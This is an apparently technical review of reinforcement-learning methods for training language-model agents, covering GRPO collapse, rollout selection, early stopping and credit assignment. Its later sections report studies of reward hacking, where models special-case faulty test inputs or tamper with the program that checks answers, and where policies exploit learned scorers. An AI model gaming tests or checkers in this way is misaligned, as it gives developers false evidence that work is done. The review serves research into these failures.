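Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine. All four of their models, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps when trained with plain GRPO. They checked the first query of each failed attempt in one 3-billion-parameter model and counted it as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt's query. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts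 began with a correct query, and GRPO was penalizing all of them.

Deng and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers can also make right answers less likely. They took questions with both right and wrong answers, applied a single GRPO update, and compared the likelihood of the right answers before and after. Between training steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that likelihood on more than half of the questions. They prove that this can happen when the wrong answers have low probability and the model represents them much like the right ones. The policy then becomes less confident, which makes later penalties more harmful, and the process accelerates until the gradients explode. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a milder, single-turn form of this effect in maths, and reduces it by softening the penalty on the tokens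 responsible.

Deng and colleagues keep the failed attempts in training and add a penalty whenever an update lowers the total likelihood of an action in an attempt with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. With this penalty, training no longer collapsed. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 39.6% at GRPO's best checkpoint before the collapse to 48.3%.

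Their results table also includes a rare comparison between GRPO and imitating only winning trajectories on a multi-turn task. Rejection sampling scored 26.5% with 3-billion-parameter models and 34.8% with 7-billion-parameter models. Despite its collapse, GRPO reached 31.2% and 33.6% on the two 3-billion-parameter models and 35.0% and 39.6% on the two 7-billion-parameter models. So failures destabilized training here, but leaving them out did not produce better scores.

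It is hard to say which failures to keep. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This would favour the top-L rule over maximum variance, because when returns are graded, top-L keeps the best failures and maximum variance keeps the worst. But most of the actions in an agent's near miss may be correct, and GRPO penalizes them along with the mistake.

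The top-L rule doesn't reduce the combined penalty on failures in hard tasks, because each failure left in the group counts for more. At a 25% success rate, the combined penalty rises slightly.

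## Compute spent on attempts that had already failed

The selection rules compared so far all choose among finished attempts, so the trainer has to run each attempt to the end before it can discard it. In the jammed Sokoban puzzle, the agent's first push made the puzzle unsolvable, but the agent keeps moving until it runs out of turns. The compute spent after a failure depends on how much compute a full attempt uses and how early the attempt fails.

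### What one attempt costs

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an agent's attempt uses time and compute. The agent generates tokens, repeatedly processes a growing context, and waits for tools or the environment. Because the context grows, late turns tend to take more compute than early ones.

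The environment can take more time than the model. A coding agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computer in which it can run programs safely, and the training system has to start and reset it. When environments timed out in *RollArt* (2025), a system for training agents on several tasks at once, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resets alone took 78% of the time spent generating attempts.

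The slowest attempt also delays the whole group. *Heddle* (2026) reports that one coding agent's longest completion time was more than four times the median. *Pacemaker* (2026) gives an example in which one slow attempt in a group of eight delayed the seven finished ones by a factor of 3.2.

Generation usually takes most of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements from 70% to over 90%, and they measured 49% and 58% themselves on shorter responses. The share varies a lot between setups. In Liu and colleagues' setup, described earlier, updates took 3 to 5 times as long as generation.

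Top-L selection uses all of this compute before the policy learns anything, because it ranks attempts by return and the return isn't final until an attempt ends. Of the 512 attempts Djuhera and colleagues generate per step, the 256 they discard at this stage take about as much compute as the 256 they keep. Doubling the number of attempts also makes an unusually slow one more likely.

Some systems shorten the wait by starting more attempts than they need, pausing the unfinished ones once enough have finished, and resuming them in a later step. This reduces idle time but not the total number of tokens. It also fits poorly with selection by return, since the trainer would be choosing the best attempt only among those that finished quickly.

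### A model with fatal mistakes

A simple model gives a sense of how much of the compute comes too late to matter. Suppose the agent avoids a fatal mistake with probability 0.8 at each turn, independently of other turns and attempts. Nothing can undo a mistake, and every attempt runs to its last turn. An attempt of $K$ turns then succeeds with probability $0.8^K$. The expected number of turns up to and including the fatal one, or up to the end if there is none, is

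$$1+0.8+\dots+0.8^{K-1}=\frac{1-0.8^K}{0.2}.$$

Once an attempt has failed, all its later turns are wasted. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $0.8^K$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-0.8^K)^n$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance.

| Turns per attempt | Success rate | Share of turns after the fatal one | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Total turns |
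|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 33% | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 55% | 27 | 270 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 75% | 259 | 5,180 |

Djuhera and colleagues limit attempts to 5 turns in Sokoban and FrozenLake and 10 in WebShop, so their experiments are at the low-compute end of this table. With 20 turns per attempt, a group of 32 attempts would contain no success 69% of the time, and GRPO would then get no training signal from the group's 640 turns.

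Stopping every attempt right after its fatal mistake would cut the 270 turns to about 120 and the 5,180 to about 1,280. The number of turns would still grow more than tenfold when the task doubles in length, because stopping failed attempts early doesn't make success more likely. Retrying only the failed turn would take an average of 1.25 tries per turn, or 25 tries for a 20-turn task, which is why selecting actions during the attempt is attractive.

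The model's biggest omission is that agents can recover from mistakes. For example, a WebShop agent that opens the wrong product can go back to the search page. Suppose an agent that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of recovering at each later turn. The success rate at 10 turns then rises from 10.7% to 24.5%, and more than half of the successful attempts will have gone wrong at some point. A rule that stopped every attempt at its first mistake would discard all of those successes.

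The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that all turns are equally risky. A real policy may make the same mistake in every attempt at a task, in which case 27 attempts would not be enough. With some failures, no compute is spent after the failure, because the attempt ends at once, as when the agent falls into a hole in FrozenLake.

### Stopping groups that have converged

Groups whose attempts all earn the same reward are an obvious place to save compute, because they give GRPO no training signal. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, say that such groups typically make up around 40% of the total. Their evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Of 100 groups of eight attempts, 25 had all eight fail, 14 had all eight succeed, and 61 had mixed results.

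The rule pauses a group after 10 of its 30 steps and compares the action sequences so far. For each pair of attempts, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, the trainer stops the whole group and leaves it out of the update. The idea is that eight attempts that have taken almost the same actions for ten steps will probably end the same way, whether they are all on course to succeed or all stuck in a loop.

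The rule stopped 21 of the 100 groups, 17 of which would have ended with equal rewards, and saved 14.0% of the step budget. Even with perfect knowledge of the outcomes, a rule acting at step 10 would have saved only 23.1%. The rule stopped only 10 of the 25 groups in which every attempt failed, because attempts can fail in many different ways.

In full training runs of 60 updates, repeated with four random seeds, the rule cut total time by 10.7%. Success on 50 held-out tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, a difference that Zhai and Wang say is not significant. They attribute the possible gain to larger updates. The trainer averages the gradient over all attempts in a batch, so removing those with zero advantage made the average 1.16 times as large. A higher learning rate would have roughly the same effect.

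This method does not reduce the compute wasted in mixed groups. If seven attempts have made a fatal mistake and the eighth is about to succeed, all eight keep running.

### Stopping individual attempts

To stop a single attempt early, the trainer must predict how it will end. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for maths problems using quantities that PPO already computes. At each token, it measures how much less likely the sampled token was than the most likely one. When the running average of this gap is large compared with the value function's prediction, *ESPO* stops the attempt and assigns a reward of −1.

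With a 7-billion-parameter model, this stopping rule used 22% fewer tokens than PPO and raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 71.2% to 73.2%. On the 2024 AIME, a control that stopped attempts at random at the same rate scored 42.4%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO and 46.3% for the rule, so shorter attempts alone don't explain the gain. A model that is confidently wrong produces almost no gap for the rule to detect. An agent that always makes the same fatal push in Sokoban would therefore be hard to catch.

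*Prune as You Generate* (2026) introduces a method that trains a small predictor of success and uses it to stop some maths attempts, aiming for a balance of right and wrong answers among the rest. Training ran up to 1.7 times as fast. The method must generate 512 tokens of each answer before judging it, and its tests did not include agents.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) compares an agent's unfinished attempt with earlier attempts at the same task. A small neural network turns the actions and responses so far into a point, and the predicted chance of success depends on whether this point is closer to the average success or the average failure. Once that chance is high or low enough, the trainer stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as its reward, which saves compute on likely successes as well as likely failures.

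An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on simulated retail customer service, with 16 attempts per task and three runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 20.8% of the test tasks. The earlier attempts came either from the current run or from a larger model that had tried the tasks beforehand.

| Source of earlier attempts | Confidence needed to stop | Attempts always finished | Compute saved | Success after training |
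|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 16 | – | 35.0 ± 3.6% |
| Current run | 0.80 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6 ± 2.1% |
| Current run | 0.70 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2 ± 2.8% |
| Current run | 0.70 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8 ± 6.1% |
| Current run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8 ± 3.0% |
| Larger model | 0.80 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9 ± 3.7% |
| Larger model | 0.70 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3 ± 3.4% |

Gill and colleagues call the result at 47.3% comparable to plain GRPO because it is within one standard deviation. That is a loose standard with three runs, and this setting kept only 78% of the improvement that training normally brings. The only setting without a visible loss saved 10%, about as much as Zhai and Wang's much simpler rule.

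Prediction also works better in some environments than in others. In a test on completed attempts, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have stopped 45% of customer-service attempts early, with 84% of the predictions correct. On simulated medical diagnosis, the predictions were close to chance at every threshold.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) takes the idea further for coding agents. Its method stops attempts before they finish, scores the unfinished work against a rubric written by a teacher model, and trains on those scores. The aim is to credit partial progress, such as finding the module responsible for a bug without finishing the fix.

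### PATR

PATR is the method of Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that stops weak attempts and extends promising ones. It starts with four attempts, called branches, and pauses them at regular intervals, every 5 turns in FrozenLake and every 13 in software repair. A scorer then gives each unfinished branch a score between 0 and 1, and one of three things happens:

- **Expansion.** The policy continues a high-scoring branch in two separate ways from the same state, and these two continuations replace the original. In software repair, the two best branches expand at each pause.
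- **Survival.** A branch with a middling score continues unchanged until the next pause.
- **Pruning.** A branch stops if its score is more than 0.5 below the median, or if the agent has repeated the same action six times in a row.

Suppose four branches score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The median is 0.65, so the cutoff is 0.15. The last branch stops, the first two become four, and the third continues, leaving five active branches. The rule is cautious because no score is below zero, so it can't prune anything by score when the median is 0.5 or less. A group in which every branch looks bad therefore continues in full unless the agent is repeating itself.

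The scorer only determines where compute is used. GRPO still trains on the ordinary task reward, and the group includes the pruned branches. In FrozenLake, the score combines the reward so far with the length of the shortest safe path to the goal. For software repair, Li and colleagues tried a process reward model, which is trained to rate single steps, and a code-specialized language model acting as a judge. Scoring also takes compute, since both scorers have 7 billion parameters and the policy they guide has 4 billion.

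The table gives success rates in percent. ARPO is an earlier method that branches where the policy is uncertain, and random branching uses PATR's tree without the scores.

| Method | FrozenLake, 0.5B | FrozenLake, 3B | SWE-Bench Verified, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.5 | 66.8 | 22.2 |
| DAPO | 71.0 | 72.7 | 24.6 |
| ARPO | 69.7 | 68.7 | 25.4 |
| Random branching | 56.3 | 72.7 | 24.8 |
| PATR (best scorer) | 75.8 | 74.3 | 27.2 |

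PATR came first in all three columns, but its lead over random branching was large only for the smallest model. On SWE-Bench Verified, it beat ARPO by nine tasks out of 500. The score there was also sensitive to the pause interval. Pausing every 15 turns instead of every 13 lowered it to 23.4%, while pausing every 20 gave 24.6%. There is no obvious reason for 15 to be worse than both, so some of these differences are probably noise.

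One of their comparisons bears directly on best-of-N selection. Leaving the pruned branches out of the GRPO group lowered the score from 27.2% to 25.8% with the process reward model and from 26.0% to 23.4% with the judge. A failed attempt can be stopped early and still be used for training, which here worked better than discarding it.

### Sharing computation across common prefixes

Branches that split from the same prefix need that prefix only once. In a 50-turn software task, PATR pauses at turns 13, 26 and 39. If nothing ends early, the four branches grow to six, eight and finally ten. The policy then generates

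$$4\times13+6\times13+8\times13+10\times11=344$$

turns, whereas ten separate attempts would take 500. The eight separate attempts that Li and colleagues give GRPO would take 400.

The saving doesn't automatically extend to the update, because an ordinary trainer treats the ten branches as ten full-length texts and processes the shared turns again for each. In *psRL*, Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) built a training system that processes a shared prefix once and reuses the stored intermediate results. A mask keeps each branch's advantage separate, so the shared tokens still receive the correct gradient from every branch. On records from real agent training, the system reached up to 5.2 times the throughput of existing systems.

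Sharing computation across common prefixes saves much less with independent attempts, which best-of-N uses. Yu and colleagues measured the share of tokens that belong to a prefix also found in another training sample. For independent attempts, it was 12% on ALFWorld, 14% on WebShop, and about 52% for a search agent. The rates of 90% or more that they report come from methods that turn every prefix of an attempt into a separate training sample, which creates most of the repetition. With independent attempts, the update took 19% to 32% of training time. If update time is proportional to the number of tokens, perfect sharing on WebShop or ALFWorld would save less than 5% of total training time.

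### Slow starters and biased data

Any rule that stops attempts early will sometimes stop one that would have succeeded. Zhai and Wang's rule stopped four groups that included such attempts. The agent searched drawers in the same order in every attempt, so the first ten actions matched, but only some attempts later found the object. Most successful attempts on ALFWorld finish between steps 15 and 25, so an attempt that has not succeeded by step 10 may be normal.

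Gholipour and colleagues consider early stopping best suited to maths, where a wrong step often ruins the rest of the attempt, and riskier for agents whose reward depends on a late action. Of the early-stopping methods in their survey, only ESPO had a measured loss of good attempts, which averaged 2.7%.

Keeping a stopped attempt in the training data as a failure does more harm than missing a success. Suppose an agent would read three product descriptions and then choose the right sneakers. A scorer that rewards visible progress may stop it at the third page, and GRPO then makes careful reading less likely. Over many updates, the policy can shift towards openings that score well. Li and colleagues warn that their process reward model may give higher scores to actions with longer responses.

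Expansion introduces a different bias. When a branch splits in two, its early actions appear in two attempts, so they count twice in the update. Halving each continuation's weight would largely correct this, but PATR weights all attempts equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that it is limited because the current policy still chooses every action. Djuhera and colleagues object that Li's group did not measure it.

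A fixed cutoff can also prevent a model from learning how to finish. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports this problem in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. When training used only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the student gradually lost the ability to stop. By step 250, its answers averaged about 20,000 tokens and 57% of them hit the length limit, compared with 10,000 tokens and 20% after training on complete answers. Another method that shortened answers, but gave every position some chance of inclusion, came within 0.7 points of full training's accuracy.

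A trainer can take the same precaution with agents by letting a random share of the attempts finish regardless of the prediction, as Gill and colleagues do with 4 of the 16 in some settings. The finished attempts supply true rewards and show how often the predictor is wrong. The trainer can then cap the share of successful runs that are aborted and catch as many failures as possible within that limit, much as *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does for coding agents.

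### The case for finishing every attempt

Selection at the end avoids all of these problems because it ranks attempts by their outcomes. It needs no scorer, threshold or guess about which openings are promising. When the environment's check is exact, as in WebShop and the grid games, an attempt that succeeds slowly still ranks as a success.

Best-of-N selection is also easy to run in parallel. The 32 attempts don't interact until the end, so a trainer can run them on separate machines. PATR has to compare all active branches with their median at every pause, so fast branches wait for slow ones several times per attempt instead of once.

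Branching also requires saved states. Copying a Sokoban grid is easy, but a coding agent's state includes its files, installed packages and running programs. The trainer has to copy the whole sandbox or rebuild it by repeating the earlier commands. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* describes rebuilding the sandbox this way just to measure the progress of an unfinished attempt. In a random environment such as FrozenLake, repeating the same moves may not lead to the same place.

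For tasks of 5 or 10 turns, these practical advantages may well outweigh the wasted turns. They are less likely to do so in a 50-turn software task, where one early mistake can tie up a sandbox for dozens of turns. Even there, a rule that stops only obvious failures, such as an agent repeating the same command, would keep most of the simplicity of running every attempt to the end and require no saved states.

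## Why a good result can reinforce bad intermediate actions

The final result of an attempt shows whether it succeeded, but not which actions helped. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* describes an agent that fixed a software bug, so its attempt counts as a success. But the agent also opened an unrelated file and, against its instructions, started editing code before reproducing the bug. Training on this attempt reinforces both of those actions along with the fix.

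### One return for every action

As the four attempts at the sneaker task showed, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Imitation also weights all the actions in an attempt equally. Selecting the best L of N attempts doesn't change this, because it only determines which attempts enter the update.

Suppose the store's search page lists several similar sneakers. If the agent reads a product's description before choosing, it buys the right pair 60% of the time. If it guesses from the picture, it succeeds 40% of the time. The policy reads the description half the time and guesses the other half, and the return is 1 for buying the right pair and 0 otherwise.

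Suppose the agent reads and succeeds in 30% of attempts, and guesses and succeeds in 20%. Half of all attempts then succeed, and 40% of those successes contain the worse action, guessing. Sampling more attempts doesn't lower that share. With 32 attempts, about 6 of the 16 expected successes include a guess, and with 1,000 attempts, about 200 of the 500 do. Even a trainer that keeps only one successful attempt has a 40% chance of keeping one with a guess, since every success has the same return.

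Under the settings described earlier, PPO gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful reading that succeeds, even with an accurate value function. The advantage is the final return minus the prediction made before the action. That prediction is 0.5 before the agent chooses, so both actions get +0.5. The value function only adjusts the credit for later turns. After a guess, its prediction falls to 0.4, so the remaining actions of a successful attempt get +0.6 instead of the +0.4 they would get after a reading.

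Another setting would separate the two actions. Temporal-difference credit scores an action by how much the prediction changes between just before and just after it. The table compares the credit that the choice itself receives under each method, with a large group for GRPO.

| Choice and result | GRPO | Return minus prediction | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, succeeded | +1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
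| Read, failed | −1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Guessed, succeeded | +1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Guessed, failed | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The last column depends on an accurate value function. A value function trained only on kept attempts that succeeded would predict 1 after either choice, so the column would show no difference between reading and guessing.

### How repeated rounds shape the actions

Outcome selection still favours the better action. If the policy learns to reproduce the mix of actions in its successful attempts, it reads 60% of the time after one round. In the next round, reading produces successes in 36% of all attempts and guessing in 16%, so reading's share of the successes is 36/52, or 69%. A third round raises it to 77%. Each round multiplies the odds of reading by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and reading passes 99% after 12 rounds. A single small update moves the policy less than a full round does.

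The speed depends on how much the action matters. If reading succeeded 52% of the time and guessing 48%, reaching 99% would take 58 rounds. Most single actions in a long task probably change the chance of success only slightly, so this slower case may be more typical.

GRPO also favours reading on average. In a large group, reading gets an average advantage of +0.2 and guessing −0.2, but each attempt gets +1 or −1, so these averages are noisy in small groups. If the agent reads in 8 of 16 attempts and guesses in the other 8, guessing succeeds more often than reading in 14% of such groups, and the update then favours guessing.

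Selection by final result doesn't correct actions that don't affect that result. Suppose the agent sometimes opens an unrelated product and goes back, with enough turns left to finish. This detour is as common among successes as among all attempts, so selection by a return of 0 or 1 leaves its frequency unchanged on average, though in a single run the frequency can rise or fall by chance. Sokoban does penalize such detours, because each action lowers the return.

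Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove a general version of this rule for a simplified language model that trains only on successful attempts. At each step, the model chooses among fixed skills. For each skill, they define the task-advantage ratio as

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill chosen})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill not chosen})}.$$

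Training makes the skill more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. In the sneaker example, the ratio is 1.5 for reading and 1 for the pointless detour.

If the correct skill has a large enough advantage at every step, the number of updates the model needs to learn the whole correct sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, the model can take exponentially long to learn the sequence or can settle on a wrong one.

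The ratio also depends on the current policy. Suppose the agent reads the description but then often gets lost on the page and runs out of turns. Reading may succeed less often than guessing, and training will remove a habit that would have helped once the agent could navigate better. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can cause this kind of failure even on very simple problems. Their model treats the choices at different steps separately, but a real language model uses the same weights at every step, so the exact rates may not apply to it.

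### Whether correct answers lead to correct reasoning

Most of the evidence on this question comes from maths, where a chain of reasoning takes the place of the agent's actions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers is enough to favour correct reasoning. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

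- Correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and incorrect reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$.
- The group is large enough to give a stable mean and standard deviation, and its rewards are not all equal.

Let $c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average GRPO advantage is then

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning},\qquad -\frac{c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect reasoning}.$$

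With the sneaker numbers, $c=0.5$, $\alpha=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.5$, these are +0.2 and −0.2, as before. The result depends mostly on the first assumption. It is reasonable for most maths problems, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in which a bias from pretraining leads the model to the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training then reinforces the bias. The theorem also classifies each chain as a whole, so it doesn't show that training removes a single bad step from a chain that usually works.

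Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. They also tested the models with a stricter measure that required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning several times per answer. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a fifth benchmark, which includes many physics problems.

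They also repeated the DAPO training to see when the change occurs. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward, for both easy and hard questions. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most easy training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This fits how GRPO works, since a group with only correct answers provides no signal to correct the remaining flaws.

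Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to check three language models' correct answers and classified 20 to 40% of those answers as having flawed reasoning, such as guessing or skipping steps. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed around 30%.

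The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain part of the disagreement. Reasoning is also difficult to judge, and Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. Both groups' results are compatible with the theorem, which gives the direction of the average update but not its speed.

Penalizing flawed but correct answers appears to help. *FAPO* gives a reward of 1 for a sound correct answer, 0 for a flawed correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of ten has two sound answers, two flawed ones and six wrong ones. The mean reward is −0.4, so the flawed answers still get a positive advantage. If the group instead has four sound answers, four flawed and two wrong, the mean is +0.2 and the flawed answers get a negative advantage. Training therefore reinforces flawed answers early on, when wrong answers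 outnumber sound ones, and discourages them later as the model improves. In a preliminary experiment that treated flawed answers as wrong from the start, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when a model reasons before giving a verdict, its reasoning must contain information about which steps are valid if the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the model becomes accurate, and the right verdict depends closely on the steps' validity. The guarantee weakens if training doesn't make the verdicts accurate.

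### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows that training on only good results can make a model behave worse. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass it only by writing a special case for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

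The model first generated solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. Best-of-10 sampling was then used to find honest solutions, and any remaining hacks were filtered out. Manual checks caught two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.

A model fine-tuned on these solutions and their reasoning, but without the prompt that had encouraged hacking, hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. A control model, trained on the same solutions with the prompt left in, hacked less than it had before training.

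The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a conditional to satisfy the faulty tests before settling on the correct logic. The filter checked only the final program, so reasoning about special-casing did not affect whether a trace passed.

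The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. The honest programs may have influenced those two models more because the models had less to learn about considering a hack. Every model hacked more when the prompt was removed than when it was left in. This suggests that the readable content of the reasoning contributed to the effect, not just a hidden pattern specific to GPT-4o-mini's outputs.

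This is good evidence that selecting on results can leave bad reasoning in the data, but weaker evidence that ordinary best-of-N training causes hacking. Ordinary training normally uses the same prompt to generate attempts and to train the model on them, and the control with an unchanged prompt improved. The researchers tested one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain hacking by today's leading models. They also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

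### What theory proves about step-by-step feedback

Feedback on every step seems obviously more informative than a single total, but the total can be nearly as useful under some conditions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of $n$ trajectories in which each trajectory shows only its total reward. The learner looks for a reward function over single actions whose sums match the totals. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. Up to a constant factor, the error in estimating any policy's expected return is then at most

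$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy in question reaches a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. Learning from total rewards is then no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$.

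The result is surprising because a learner could overrate the search, underrate the purchase by the same amount, and still match the total. But if many trajectories pass through the same product page, with different actions before and after it, the errors would have to cancel in every combination, which is possible only if they vary little across actions.

The argument depends on situations recurring, which limits how far it applies to language-model agents. If an agent reads its whole history, two different histories never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that when the situation includes all the text so far, covering single actions amounts to covering whole trajectories, and the data required can then grow exponentially with trajectory length.

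The theorem also covers only step-by-step feedback that gives the environment's true reward for each action. In WebShop that reward is zero at every turn before the purchase, so the step rewards and the total contain the same information. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from labels that measure progress.

A second theorem in the same paper does concern progress. It states that a trainer can use the advantage function of any policy as a step reward without changing which policy is optimal. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the current situation. Over a trajectory, these differences add up, on average, to the new policy's improvement over the old one. Using the expected return itself as the step reward can fail, because an agent one click away from the right purchase would collect a reward of almost 1 for every turn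 it waited.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that gathers its own data and learns a near-optimal policy from total rewards alone. The number of attempts it needs grows with $H^3$ and with a similar measure of coverage. The algorithm requires function classes rich enough to represent the values and rewards. It must estimate both together, because a learner that fits the rewards first can get stuck where its exploration produces no useful data.

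Learning only from a trajectory's total reward can provably take far more attempts than learning from a reward after each step. In a two-step problem with known dynamics and a reward that depends on $d$ parameters, any learner given only totals needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$. With a reward after each step, known algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The task has only two steps, so the gap comes from the structure of the reward rather than the length of the task.

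These theorems don't describe GRPO, which doesn't estimate a reward for each action. They show that total rewards sometimes contain enough information to assign credit, but not whether a particular training method extracts it.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

An agent in WebShop can still buy the right sneakers through a lucky guess. An imperfect scorer can also give high scores to attempts that haven't solved the task, like the wrong programs that passed their public tests. Selection favours such attempts because it picks the highest score, whatever the cause. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Then on average half of the winner's lead over an average attempt is due to error.

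Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a check passes every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. About 5% of the passing attempts are wrong if the policy is correct half the time, but 71% are wrong if it is correct only 2% of the time. With 32 attempts at the harder task, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes but only a 48% chance that at least one is correct. A small error rate in the check therefore does the most damage when successes are rare, which is also when best-of-N selection is most useful.

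Training then amplifies the error. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts. Attempts with the exploit always pass, while attempts without it pass 10% of the time. If the policy learns to reproduce its passing attempts, the exploit's share rises to 9%, 50% and 91% over three rounds. Careful reading rose only from 50% to 77% in three rounds because its advantage over the alternative was much smaller.

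Countdown-Code, a test environment from Wang (2026), lets a model either solve a maths problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer, which makes such exploits measurable. Fine-tuning taught models to tamper even when only a small fraction of the training examples contained tampering.

Scoring individual steps can improve selection. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a scorer trained on step-by-step labels picked the best of 500 maths solutions significantly more accurately than scorers trained on outcomes. But as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, a step scorer is a learned model, so it can be biased or badly calibrated, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* explains that these errors are likely in situations missing from the scorer's training data, and that optimization can lead the policy into them.

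Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, limit this risk by using the step scorer only to choose data, so the policy never trains directly on its scores. They keep equal numbers of correct answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. They report better final answers and better reasoning than strong baselines, with less dependence on an accurate scorer. The approach fits best-of-N training well because it changes only the ranking, but it discards the near misses that a progress score would keep.

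Djuhera and colleagues' ranking by progress has a similar safeguard. Their WebShop score could be too high for a page that has the right words but shows the wrong product. However, if a failed attempt entered the group because of an inflated score, it would still count as a failure in the update.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Some methods keep complete attempts but assign credit to individual actions afterwards. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which finds states that occur more than once in a group of attempts, collects every action taken from each of those states, and compares what followed. States repeat because all attempts at a task start from the same state and agents often return to the same page or room.

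GiGPO scores each action by its discounted return, which is the final reward reduced slightly for every turn between the action and the end of the attempt. It then subtracts the average score of actions taken from the same state, optionally divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the attempt's ordinary advantage.

Their WebShop example has two attempts that reach the same search page. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the correct item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "Next Page" and never finds the product. If the reward shrinks by 5% per turn and the agent buys the item one turn after clicking it, the three actions score as follows.

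| Action from the search page | Discounted return | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Clicked the wrong item, then recovered | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Clicked "Next Page" | 0 | −0.60 |

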